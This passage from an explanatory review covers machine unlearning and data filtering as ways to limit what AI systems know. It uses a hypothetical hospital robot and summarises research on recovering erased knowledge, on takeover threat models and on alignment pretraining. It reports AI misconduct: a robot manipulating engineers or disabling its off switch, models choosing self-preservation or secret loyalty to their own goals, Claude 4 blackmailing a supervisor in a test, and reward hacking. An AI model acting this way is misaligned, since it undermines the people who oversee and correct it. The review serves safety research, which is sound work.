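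In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for losses that standard tests miss. Unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to as many as 98.7 percent of the test questions, all of which the original model could answer. That is the worst result, from questions generated to find failures, so it does not show how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

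Operators would benefit from knowing about such damage before they cause it. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects, drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each subject, and ran unlearning separately on each of the 100 sets. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

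On a version of Llama 3.1, gradient ascent without a retain term multiplied perplexity by an average of 5.20 on the passages it was meant to remove, 3.80 on other passages about the same subject and 2.42 on passages about other subjects. Accuracy on a multiple-choice quiz fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively. The model still answered 52 percent of the questions on the target passages correctly, yet it lost nearly a third as much accuracy on unrelated subjects as on the target. Two other methods, NPO and UNDIAL, did less damage but also removed much less of the target knowledge, multiplying perplexity on the target passages by at most 1.65. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate its own predictions with the unwanted words made less likely.

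To compare runs that forget to different degrees, Su and colleagues divide the collateral damage by the intended damage:

ρ = ln(perplexity ratio on other text) / ln(perplexity ratio on forgotten text).

A ρ of 0 means unlearning didn't harm the other text, and a ρ of 1 means unlearning damaged it as much as the target. For the averages above, ρ is ln 3.80 / ln 5.20, or about 0.81, for text on the same subject and 0.54 for text on other subjects.

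They then trained simple statistical models to predict ρ from features of the two sets of text, such as their length and vocabulary. The best single predictor was how far apart the sets were in meaning. On subjects left out of the training, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of damage was as high as 0.93 for gradient ascent, but sometimes only about 0.51 for NPO. In a separate check on Llama, the correlations were between 0.54 and 0.59 for all three methods, so the accuracy of the predictions is uncertain.

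The predictor also has to learn from dozens of earlier unlearning runs, which the operators of one robot won't have. They could still use distance in meaning as a rough guide, which would lead them to expect the most damage to what the robot knows about engineers at other companies.

### Keeping one use of a concept and losing another

Barez and colleagues consider unlearning hardest when the operators want to erase and keep knowledge of the same thing. Details of a security flaw help the person who repairs it as well as the person who exploits it. A model can also assemble a harmful ability from harmless parts, so developers who want to be sure of removing the ability have to remove the parts too. For example, a model could reconstruct an attack on a computer system from basic programming concepts, which a programming assistant needs.

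A hospital robot would need the same skills to manipulate an engineer as it uses to explain to a nurse why a delivery is late.

Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, tested whether unlearning can remove only the harmful use of a concept. They collected 2,583 pairs of examples about 68 concepts, including encryption and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. One example in each pair uses the concept to do harm, and the other uses it legitimately. They trained language models on both halves and then made them unlearn the harmful half. Another model graded how harmful the answers to harmful requests were and how helpful the answers to legitimate ones were. The difference shows how well a model keeps the two uses apart:

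separation = helpfulness − harmfulness.

The table gives the results for a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves, no unlearning | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Both halves, then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Both halves, then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Both halves, then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
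| Both halves, then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Legitimate half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Legitimate half, plus refusals of harmful requests | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Gradient ascent nearly eliminated the harmful answers but made the legitimate ones much less helpful, even with a retain term. RMU did best of the four methods, but it achieved only 50% of the separation between legitimate and harmful answers shown by the model that never trained on the harmful half of the data. Training a model to refuse harmful requests also worked better than unlearning, although Kale and Harris did not test whether that model could still do harm if somebody got around its refusals.

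RMU reached a separation of 0.53 on the largest model tested, a 32-billion-weight version of Qwen, so size may help. The methods' settings were not tuned for each model, and better settings might improve the scores. But the test was easy in some respects. The models had learned the harmful answers in a short final stage of training. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 wrote the legitimate ones, so a model could partly tell them apart by style.

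The operators of the hospital robot want a similar separation. The robot should still think of its makers as people whose safety notices it follows, but not as people it could deceive. In the experiment, the model affected which concepts were easiest to separate more than the method did. Automation was among the easiest for three of the four methods on a small Qwen model and among the hardest for all four on Llama. Success with one robot would therefore be weak evidence that the approach would work on another.

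### Safeguards that need the knowledge

Some of the lost knowledge may have been keeping the robot safe. Barez and colleagues warn that a model that has forgotten how security flaws work may fail to notice and avoid them when it writes software. Or suppose a visitor to the hospital claims to work for the robot's manufacturer and asks it to switch off its emergency stop. A robot that has forgotten its manufacturer can't check the claim, while one that remembers might notice that the company never makes such requests, or ask for the right credentials.

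Unlearning may also interfere with other safety measures. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model that loses one method of making a dangerous chemical may find another that is harder to detect. They also expect the performance losses from several safety techniques to add up, and think that repeated cycles of unlearning and retraining might make a model resist later changes. Each round of unlearning starts from a model that earlier rounds have damaged, and the operators would need a new round each time the robot learned about another company engineer. Most of these claims are supported by examples rather than measurements, although the growing damage from repeated unlearning requests is a familiar problem in the field.

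The evidence on whether removing knowledge makes models easier to misuse is mixed. Filtering out toxic text made some models easier to trick into harmful behaviour, but replacing medical words made Rathi and Radford's model better at learning to decline health questions. Both results make sense if recognising a subject usually takes less knowledge than misusing it. A model can decline a medical question just by noticing that it is medical. Manipulation is harder to recognise because it can look like an ordinary polite request, and telling the two apart takes much the same understanding of people as manipulating them does.

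Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who worked with O'Brien on the filtering study, thinks an AI system in a high-stakes setting should know only what its job requires. His main reason is that developers can't foresee every way a system might fail. If a system has no abilities outside its job, it can't misuse them, even in situations nobody thought to test.

This suggests that developers could make a robot forget its makers by listing what it needs and keeping only that, instead of listing everything it should forget. Casper expects ordinary further training on the robot's tasks to be too weak for this, because large language models tend to keep abilities they no longer use. He suggests either selecting the training data strictly from the start or distilling the model into a new network on its intended tasks alone, which tends to remove other abilities. He noted that researchers had not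 yet studied this kind of compression systematically as a way to limit what a model can do.

Casper accepts that many systems have broad jobs. A welding robot in a fenced-off cell could probably manage with a short list. The hospital robot's list would have to include people, what injures them, what they ask for and who may handle which drugs. The list could leave out Okafor, but it would contain most of the general knowledge the robot could use to infer that somebody had made it.

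### Restricting who can use the knowledge

Developers could instead leave the knowledge in place and control who can use it. Wybitul (2025) proposes this in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* because some questions, such as which parts of a virus human antibodies recognise, may be harmless or dangerous depending on who asks. Unlearning removes the knowledge for vaccine researchers and terrorists alike. With access control, software sorts a model's answers into categories and releases the sensitive ones only to users with suitable credentials. An identity check costing less than two dollars might be enough for moderately risky material, while a biosafety certificate might be necessary for the most dangerous.

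Requiring credentials for questions in a restricted category would also make it harder to get around a model's refusals by splitting a dangerous request into innocent-looking questions. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries. But nobody has yet built and tested the whole scheme. It would link people's identities to what they ask, and it could exclude researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates.

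Checking the user protects against people who would misuse a model, but it does little about a robot that might use its own knowledge against its makers, because the robot doesn't have to ask anyone for access. Access control would help only if the knowledge were kept where the robot couldn't reach it during ordinary work. The operators could keep manuals and staff records in a locked database that only a service technician can open. If the makers had built the robot's model with removable modules like those of Roland and colleagues, the operators could leave the module about the company switched off until a repair required it. The robot would then have the knowledge only during maintenance, but that is also when the makers' technicians are most likely to be near it.

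## Can the agent work out or look up what was erased?

Even with the manuals and staff records locked away, the robot may eventually learn about its makers. It may infer the missing facts from other things it has learned or come across them while it works. Neither requires retraining on the erased material.

### Inferring a fact from scattered evidence

Suppose developers delete every training document that names the company that built the robot. Other documents still mention where its spare parts come from, which languages its warning labels use and which trade fairs displayed it. Together, these details might identify the company even though no single one does. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model can combine such evidence during training when no single document contains the answer.

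The researchers gave Paris the invented name "City 50337" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements about its distance and direction from other cities. They did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 statements each. In principle, three exact distances are usually enough to locate a city. The first puts it on a circle around a known city, the second narrows this to at most two points, and the third shows which is right. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that a close neighbour would not reveal the answer. They also added random errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised.

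They then asked the model to name the city without showing it any distances, and on average it was right 56 percent of the time. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked to choose the city's typical food from dishes of that country and its neighbours, it gave the right dish a probability of 57 percent. The fine-tuning had included no questions like these.

For comparison, the researchers put up to 200 of the statements into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model without this fine-tuning and asked for an immediate answer, which essentially failed. The fine-tuned models therefore probably worked out the cities during training, rather than by recalling distances when asked. Such inferences are hard to monitor because the model never writes them down.

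In another task, the models were trained on the results of single coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 percent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. The models' answers were not very accurate, but the probabilities they gave to each answer showed which coin they had been trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4.

These abilities were unreliable. GPT-3.5 could usually define a simple function such as x + 14 after training on examples of its results, but it struggled with more complicated ones. Performance also varied with how the questions were worded. Each dataset concerned one narrow task, whereas clues about a real company would be scattered among a huge number of irrelevant documents. Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 would make such inferences in situations that matter for safety.

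GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. Nobody appears to have repeated the city task on the much stronger models released since, but researchers have found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of a model that can name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, without first writing down the year. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues trained models on relations such as a < b and b < c, then asked about a and c. The models' performance depended on the complexity of the task.

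The security blog post *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* describes a model that researchers fine-tuned to give outdated names for species of birds. The model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The researchers' own paper, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, cautions that explaining such a result afterwards is different from predicting what a model will infer from a new dataset. Developers who leave harmless documents about the makers in the training data likewise can't be sure what a model will infer from them.

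It may not take many clues to identify a person. If the company employs 1,024 engineers and each clue rules out half of those who remain, ten clues leave

1,024 / 2¹⁰ = 1.

The clues might include the engineer's team, office and the year they joined. Real clues overlap, since everyone on a team may work in the same office, so the robot would probably need more than ten clues.

### Could the robot notice the gap?

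The robot has more reason to look for clues if it knows that something is missing. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* that others can often detect such a gap. They used the unlearning methods RMU and NPO to make four language models forget the hazardous subjects in the WMDP benchmark. They trained a small classifier to tell an unlearned model's answers from the original model's, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

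After NPO, the classifier was almost always right, even on questions unrelated to the forgotten subjects, because NPO had made the models' answers worse in general. RMU was harder to detect from the text. The classifier was right 91 to 95 percent of the time on the forgotten subjects. On general knowledge, it was right 96 percent of the time for Yi-34B, the largest model, but only 54 percent for Zephyr-7B, the smallest. When the classifier was given a model's last activations before each word instead of the text, it was nearly always right on every subject.

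The researchers also tried to tell which questions concerned the forgotten subjects, using measures such as how evenly an unlearned model spreads its probabilities over the possible next words. They were right about more than 70 percent of the questions. Someone who suspects that a robot has forgotten something could therefore get a rough idea of what it was by asking it about many subjects.

None of this shows that a robot could detect the gap itself. The classifier was a separate program trained on labelled answers from both versions of a model, and a robot has no earlier version of itself for comparison. Nobody appears to have tested whether an unlearned model can detect what was removed.

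There is some reason to think an agent could work out what was erased. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites work by Betley and colleagues in which language models could describe behaviour they had learned through fine-tuning. If unlearning teaches a model to avoid a subject, the model might be able to report that too. Agents also read much of their own writing as they work. When Chen, Pal and colleagues asked the RMU version of Yi-34B about a forgotten subject, it repeated fragments of the question and the word "Answer". A robot that wrote similar nonsense whenever it tried to record who had repaired its arm would have evidence that something was wrong.

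The robot may not need any such trace. It knows that hospital equipment has manufacturers, and it can name the companies that made the beds, lifts and drug pumps, but not the one that made it. The operators could make this gap less obvious by erasing its knowledge of the other manufacturers too, but then it could not match a recall notice to the right pump. Whether the robot investigates the gap depends on its goals. The robot that could earn more by fooling an inspector had a reason to look for what it had lost, but the delivery robot that had lost its concept of a person did not.

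### Knowledge that comes back in a prompt

Even after perfect unlearning, a language model can pick up a new word, fact or task from its prompt without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argue in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that this ability undermines unlearning as a way to control what a model can do.

They illustrate the argument with animals. Suppose a model knows that an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, that a big, striped cat is a tiger, and that a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Its developers erase the concept of a tiger. The model still knows about cats, size and stripes, because it needs size and stripes to recognise zebras. A user can then restore the missing concept by writing that a "tiger" is a big, striped cat. If M is the original model, M′ the unlearned one and X a set of questions about tigers,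 then

M′(definition + X) ≈ M(X).

With the definition in its prompt, the unlearned model answers much as the original did. Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning. They point out that it also affects exact unlearning, because a model that had never trained on any text about tigers would still understand the definition. To prevent this, the developers would also have to erase the concepts used in the definition, and the model could then no longer reason about zebras.

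The idea of a maker is easy to rebuild in the same way. A robot that knows what companies, designs and machines are can learn from one sentence that a company designed it. The robot can't work out Okafor's name from general knowledge about engineers, so somebody has to supply the name or enough clues to find it.

*UnUnlearning* is a conceptual argument without measurements, but an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues supports it. Their filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking might keep a robot from using what it reads about its makers by disrupting how it processes that text, but the robot might then also be unable to follow a safety notice from the company.

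Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs for as long as people use it. They expect these filters to be imperfect, partly because whether a request is harmful depends on its context. They also consider teaching the model that certain subjects are off limits, but this requires developers to foresee every harmful use, and users can split a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts. A refusal can also give information away. If a robot discusses every company except one, listeners can guess which company its operators want it to forget.

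### Memory, tools and other agents

An agent gets most of its input without a user typing it. It may have cameras, search engines, stored notes and other agents to talk to, and any of these can return something that the network has forgotten. Xu and colleagues review what researchers know about forgetting in such systems. They compare studies by asking five questions, which they call layers:

- What should the system forget, and what should it keep?
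- Which parts of the system does the request cover?
- Where in those parts is the information, or where could it affect behaviour?
- What does the method change in those places?
- What do the tests show about the result?

The earlier answers limit the last one. If the request covers a whole robot but the researchers changed and tested only its language model, the tests cannot show that the robot has forgotten anything.

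They use the term split forgetting for cases where removal succeeds in one place but the information survives in another. For example, a person's old address may have passed from a record into a summary of their profile, and from there into a saved reply. Deleting the record leaves the other copies in place, and a backup could restore the record itself. The operators therefore have to deal with

the original records ∪ everything derived from them ∪ everything that could restore either,

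where ∪ means taking the sets together. Finding all of this is difficult, because a summary may express a fact in words that no search for the original would match.

After the operators delete a note, three kinds of residue may remain. Suppose the note said that Okafor wanted the robot to brake early on ramps. A summary that still mentions Okafor is content residue, because anyone can read it. If the robot keeps braking early, that is behavioural residue. If the robot could work out who made the request from its saved ramp settings and a list of visitors, that is derivational residue.

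Xu and colleagues found three studies that directly test removal in language model agents. One of them, ToolDelete, made a model forget how to use a fifth of the software tools it had learned from demonstrations. The model's score fell from 75.7 to 28.7 with those tools and stayed at about 73 with the others. The researchers did not check whether files or messages from earlier uses of the tools still contained the removed information.

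Another study removed medical information from a model's weights and its 2,000-entry memory. Afterwards, searches of the memory returned none of the 100 deleted items, but the model still answered 73 percent of the questions about them correctly. Some of those answers may have come from general medical knowledge.

In the third study, researchers planted invented secrets in 50 conversation histories, deleted the original messages, and then tried to extract the secrets from what the agent still had. They scored leakage, with zero meaning that no secret came out word for word. Deleting only the messages left a score of 0.20 for one language model and 0.22 for another, because the agent had already copied some secrets into its summaries. Writing new summaries roughly halved the scores. Only deleting everything, or replacing the secrets with markers, brought the scores to zero.

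Xu and colleagues consider this evidence early and fragmented. No study has tested plans, tool outputs, shared memory and independent agents together. The memory study did not check whether later conversations would bring the secrets back. Nobody can inspect or change every copy when some belong to other companies. The survey therefore concludes that tests of a language model alone cannot establish that a whole system has forgotten something.

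### One robot's working day

A hypothetical day for the hospital robot shows how many ways an agent can work out or look up what was erased. In this example, its operators perfectly erased knowledge of its makers from the network's weights the night before.

| Time | What reaches the robot | What it reveals | What would prevent this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | A start-up log records the source of the latest software update | The company's name | Editing the log after every update |
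| 7:30 | The camera picks up the robot's own nameplate in a lift mirror | The company and the model number | Covering the plate |
| 9:00 | A stored summary mentions last month's repair to the arm | Outsiders come to maintain the robot | Rewriting every summary of the visit |
| 10:15 | A nurse says that Okafor promised the arm wouldn't squeak | A name, and its connection with the arm | Asking staff never to mention the makers |
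| 11:30 | A web search for the model number finds a product page | The names of the company's engineers | Filtering all search results |
| 14:00 | A supplier's software agent passes on a recall notice | The manufacturer can take robots out of service | Filtering messages from other agents |
| 16:00 | A technician shows a badge and switches the robot off | Who can switch it off | Switching it off before technicians arrive |
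| 17:30 | The camera shows the guard over the arm's hinge | Somebody designed the arm to protect fingers | Erasing the idea of design |

The search is the only one of these events that the robot starts, and it might do so for an ordinary reason, such as ordering a spare wheel. The robot can also combine the clues. The nameplate gives it a model number, and searching for that number gives it a list of engineers. It can then look on the list for Okafor, whose name it heard from the nurse earlier that morning.

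The operators control the log, the nameplate and the summaries. They have less control over what nurses say and none over the company's website or the supplier's agent, so they would have to filter what the robot receives from those sources. Some of these measures would make the robot worse at its job. For instance, if it never sees recall notices, it may keep using a faulty part.

Xu and colleagues suggest reporting what share of the known routes testers have tried and what share passed. If the operators test six of the eight routes and the robot learns nothing about its makers through five of them, then

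tested = 6/8 = 75 percent, and passed = 5/8, or about 63 percent.

The robot needs only one open route to recover what was erased, so these figures don't measure the chance that it stays ignorant. They also depend on how the testers divide up the routes. Counting ten websites separately would change both percentages even if the robot stayed the same. Neither figure accounts for routes that nobody has listed.

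The tests also need repeating, because the robot can relearn the name without any change to its weights. If it saves the nurse's remark in its notes at 10:15, it will still know the name the next morning. The operators could wipe the notes every night, but the robot would then forget which patients had asked for help and which corridor was closed.

Erasing the makers from the weights could still be useful, because information the robot gets from outside is easier to monitor. The operators can record the robot's searches, messages and notes and see when it learns something about the company, but they have no such record of what it learned in pretraining.

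### Which knowledge is hard to recover?

How long the robot stays ignorant depends on the kind of knowledge erased, as well as the ways the robot could recover it. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) considers which information developers should remove from the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society, in case those systems try to seize power from the people who run them.

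Some information is very hard to rediscover by thinking. Roger's examples include specialised scientific facts and most facts about a system's own situation, such as who runs the laboratory that built it. He expects that removing these facts would probably reduce the danger even if a system were very good at reasoning that nobody can see. The system would have to plan without knowing who its opponents were or what precautions they had taken.

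A capable system with enough time could probably work out other information, such as general strategies for gaining power and reasons to hide its aims from its developers. Roger still thinks removing this information would very likely help, as long as developers monitor the reasoning a system writes down before it acts, because a system that has to work out a strategy from scratch may reveal what it is doing. Systems that study or defend against such strategies would need to keep the knowledge, so he suggests making several versions of a model that know different things.

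*Connecting the Dots* makes it less safe to rely on written reasoning, because the models it studied drew conclusions during training without writing down any of the steps. Those conclusions were simple, though, and planning a takeover would require much longer chains of reasoning.

Roger does not think developers can reliably remove a system's ability to use permitted knowledge for forbidden purposes. Removal also cannot stop a system from rediscovering information, or from learning it again when it appears in the prompt. Developers need other safeguards against these risks, such as monitoring.

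A robot's knowledge of its makers includes all of these. It cannot deduce Okafor's name by thinking alone, but it could easily work out that it has makers and that somebody can probably switch it off. Its ability to persuade whoever is in charge comes from the same skills it uses with nurses and patients.

Roger's assessment also depends on what information a system can access. A system that can't look anything up would find it hard to rediscover the names of the people who run a laboratory, but the hospital robot can find its makers' names with one search. If a robot has internet access, erasing such facts from its weights may only delay its learning them, unless the operators also restrict its searches.

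Roger expects more capable systems to be able to rediscover more, because they will need fewer clues and less time, and will find connections that their developers did not think to remove. He therefore thinks removal is useful when AI systems first become both very dangerous and very useful, especially if developers still build them in much the same way as today. He does not expect it to reduce the risk of a takeover by systems far more intelligent than people.

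## Does removing knowledge change how a model chooses to act?

Operators who erase a robot's knowledge of its makers want it to act differently, for example by leaving its off switch alone when nobody is watching. Most research on unlearning and filtering measures which questions a model can still answer, and only a few experiments have measured how a model chooses to act. The most direct of these experiments removed text about AI in general rather than text about one company.

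### Can a model learn to misbehave by reading about AI?

A language model told that it is an AI assistant has to predict what an AI assistant would do next, and many novels, films and essays describe machines that lie, seize power or refuse to be switched off. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025), Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, warned that training on such text could make models behave the way it describes. This is called self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means aims or conduct that the developers did not intend. When a reader suggested testing the idea by fine-tuning a small model on gloomy writing about AI, Turner replied that similar evidence already existed and that he was more interested in whether the effect stays strong when such text is scattered through pretraining. He also told Transformer, for its article *Why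 AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

*AI Safety Proposal*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, goes much further than removing stories about evil machines. It recommends training a powerful model only on neutral, technical data, so that it is never exposed to the ideas of life, death or the value of existing. People and specialised "safe AIs" would screen all data given to the model, and a human board would approve its updates and goals. The hope is that a model with no concept of its own survival can't try to survive. One person replied that self-preservation is an obvious instrumental goal of any rational mind.

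Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same objection in *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI smart enough to be dangerous can work out that resources are useful and that it can't achieve its goals if it is shut down. They mainly argue against the suggestion that people should stop discussing the dangers of AI in public, where future models will read about them. They think nobody should use a design that becomes unsafe when people criticise it, because somebody will always say the wrong thing online. They do accept that text about a model can affect its successor. By their account, version 3 of xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and version 4 read posts about this and concluded that it was MechaHitler too.

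The objection is strong for a model that plans, since it could learn even from a technical manual that a machine does no work while it is off. But a model might also resist shutdown because it is imitating machines it has read about. The text then works more like training in a habit than a source of knowledge about a goal or how to reach it, and removing the text could prevent the habit from forming.

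### Training with and without text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights on text that differed only in what it included about AI. The unfiltered model came from the study on filtering out dangerous biology. O'Brien, who led that study, also worked on this one. Each model read about 550 billion tokens and cost roughly $35,000 to train.

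Their filter dropped every document that contained a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language model". It also dropped documents that mentioned a robot or other intelligent being together with a negative word such as "kills" or "deceives". It flagged 9.30 percent of the text in the main part of pretraining and 7.88 percent in a shorter final part, and the researchers replaced this text by repeating other documents. Neutral pages, such as one about a robot vacuum cleaner, could pass, so the filtered model still had basic knowledge of what AI is.

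To measure the models' choices, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it loyal to the developers' written goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The misaligned answer always offers something useful for many goals, such as more resources or continued operation. The researchers based 2,671 of the questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 on a textbook.

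Before post-training, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned answer on 45 percent of the article questions, and the filtered model on 31 percent. On the textbook questions, the rates were 40 and 22 percent.

The researchers also tried adding text. For each article question, they had other language models write about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation, chooses well and explains why it rejected the alternative. These made up about 1 percent of the training text. Adding them to unfiltered text lowered the misaligned rate to 9 percent on the article questions and 6 percent on the textbook questions, for which the researchers had written no documents. They also made a set of documents in which the AI chooses badly.

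The researchers added the new documents throughout pretraining, only in its final tenth, or in a short extra stage at the end. All the models then went through the same post-training, which included training to refuse harmful requests. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the article questions, then on the textbook questions. The last column gives the average score on seven capability tests after post-training.

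| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training | After, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless | Ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 / 39.6 | 34.9 / 29.2 | 33.5 / 31.3 | 49 |
| Filtered | 30.9 / 21.7 | 30.8 / 24.6 | 27.7 / 23.1 | 48 |
| Unfiltered, good examples throughout | 9.2 / 5.9 | 13.2 / 9.6 | 9.3 / 7.1 | 45 |
| Unfiltered, good examples in final tenth | 6.0 / 4.3 | 24.2 / 21.6 | 13.8 / 13.3 | 47 |
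| Unfiltered, good examples at the end | 0.9 / 0.6 | 15.2 / 12.6 | 9.4 / 8.7 | 47 |
| Filtered, good examples throughout | 4.2 / 4.0 | 15.6 / 12.8 | 7.3 / 5.9 | 47 |
| Filtered, good examples in final tenth | 2.3 / 0.8 | 20.4 / 16.1 | 12.6 / 9.8 | 48 |
| Filtered, good examples at the end | 2.8 / 1.5 | 11.9 / 9.1 | 12.4 / 10.6 | 48 |
| Unfiltered, bad examples throughout | 50.8 / 40.1 | 26.9 / 19.0 | 20.9 / 14.5 | 46 |
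| Unfiltered, bad examples in final tenth | 67.2 / 59.8 | 44.6 / 37.9 | 42.3 / 38.0 | 48 |
| Unfiltered, bad examples at the end | 73.5 / 67.9 | 45.7 / 39.0 | 42.6 / 38.1 | 49 |

Filtering barely reduced average ability, but post-training removed much of its advantage. On the article questions, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models shrank from 14 points to 4, because post-training improved the unfiltered model's score and left the filtered model's unchanged. The good examples kept more of their effect after post-training, but reduced ability by 2 to 4 points. Once a model had good examples, filtering its other text made little difference.

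One result fits Turner's hypothesis particularly well. When the researchers prompted the finished models with "You are an AI assistant", the unfiltered model's misaligned rate on the article questions rose from 35 to 41 percent, while the filtered model's rose only from 30.8 to 31.4 percent. The word "AI" seems to have more effect on a model trained on a lot of text about AI. But the hypothesis also predicts a strong effect on the model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining, and that model's rate did not change.

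### How much do the answers show?

A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned option half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45 percent is not clearly a preference for either answer. Small models also tend to favour whichever option comes first. The researchers asked every question in both orders, which turns this habit into a rate of 50 percent. If a model goes by position on a share f of the questions, and chooses the misaligned answer at a rate m on the rest, its score is

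0.5 · f + m · (1 − f).

The unfiltered model showed the strongest preference for one answer position. If it chose by position alone on a fifth of the questions and otherwise chose like the filtered model, it would score 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.31 × 0.8, or about 35 percent. That would account for about 4 of the 14 points between the two models, and the rest would need another explanation.

The filter was crude, which makes it harder to tell what changed the models' choices. Tice and colleagues built it to catch all 230 of their sample documents about misaligned AI or similar conflicts, and accepted that it would catch much else. It removed an article about a robot that finds land mines, and many of the documents it flagged were about software, biology or the military. Some of the change may come from losing this other text. The researchers also trained each kind of model only once, so they can't tell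 how much the results would vary by chance.

The questions measure a model's answers about what an AI would do. The models had 6.9 billion weights and were too weak for long tasks with tools, so the researchers could not check whether the models' actions would match their answers. A much stronger model, GPT-5.2, chose the misaligned answer less than 1 percent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 percent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. It had the knowledge to give either answer, and which one it gave depended on the instruction. A model can also score low without this kind of filtering or added text. OLMo 3, an existing model of similar size whose post-training the researchers partly copied, scored 15 percent on the article questions.

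The filter removed documents that named OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind, but the researchers didn't test this separately from removing stories about evil machines. Their result therefore gives the hospital robot's operators little reason to erase Okafor's name. If anything, it suggests erasing accounts of robots that turn on their engineers, which can be written without knowing who Okafor is.

### Why good examples worked better than silence

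Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model did worse than the models trained on good examples because its training data contained almost nothing about how an AI should act when the stakes are high. The documents with good examples often describe an AI that considers the harmful option, recognizes its appeal and decides against it. The filtered model first encounters the harmful option in the question, along with the reason for choosing it. Its answers on personality tests were also closer to random than the other models', which the researchers attribute to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave.

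The model trained on the bad examples throughout pretraining chose the misaligned answer less often after post-training than either the unfiltered or the filtered model. The researchers think a model with a clear idea of bad conduct may be easier to train out of it, as other teams have found with toxic text. But bad examples added late in pretraining did lasting harm, and nobody has a firm explanation for the difference.

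In a LessWrong discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, a reader, Jozdien, raised a related worry about reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its trainers grade it. A model can stumble on such a trick during training even if it has never read about one. Jozdien argued that a model without the context to recognise the trick is more likely to become misaligned by learning it, and less likely to correct itself. The researchers replied that they did not expect to recommend filtering out text about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* still describes a use for filtering out certain details, such as how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which a model could use to tell when it is being watched. The case for removing this knowledge of means doesn't depend on the model imitating what it reads.

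Anthropic has also blamed its models' misconduct on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). When Claude 4 threatened in a test to reveal a supervisor's affair, it was acting as an agent with tools, but nearly all its safety training had been ordinary conversation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) think the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect, and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. In a similar test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

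Anthropic did not test this by removing such text. Instead, Kutasov and colleagues trained models further on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. This shows that new text can change a model's behavior, but it is weaker evidence that the old text caused the problem, because good examples might help whatever the cause.

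Explanations in the training data also affected how a model behaved. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant passing up a chance to misbehave, and its average misconduct rate across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The forum proposal would remove this sort of material, because its author wants a model that knows nothing about ethics.

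Tice and colleagues tried adding old novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These helped much less than the documents written to match the test questions. The researchers suggest this may be because most of the text in stories is plot and scenery, or because their models were too small to apply a lesson from a gentle story to a crisis.

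The changes Tice and colleagues made during pretraining seem to last through further training on harmless material. An early summary of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that such training made models drift back towards their earlier behaviour, but in the 2026 version, the researchers found no such drift after training the finished models on another 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions.

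### Unlearning when to deceive

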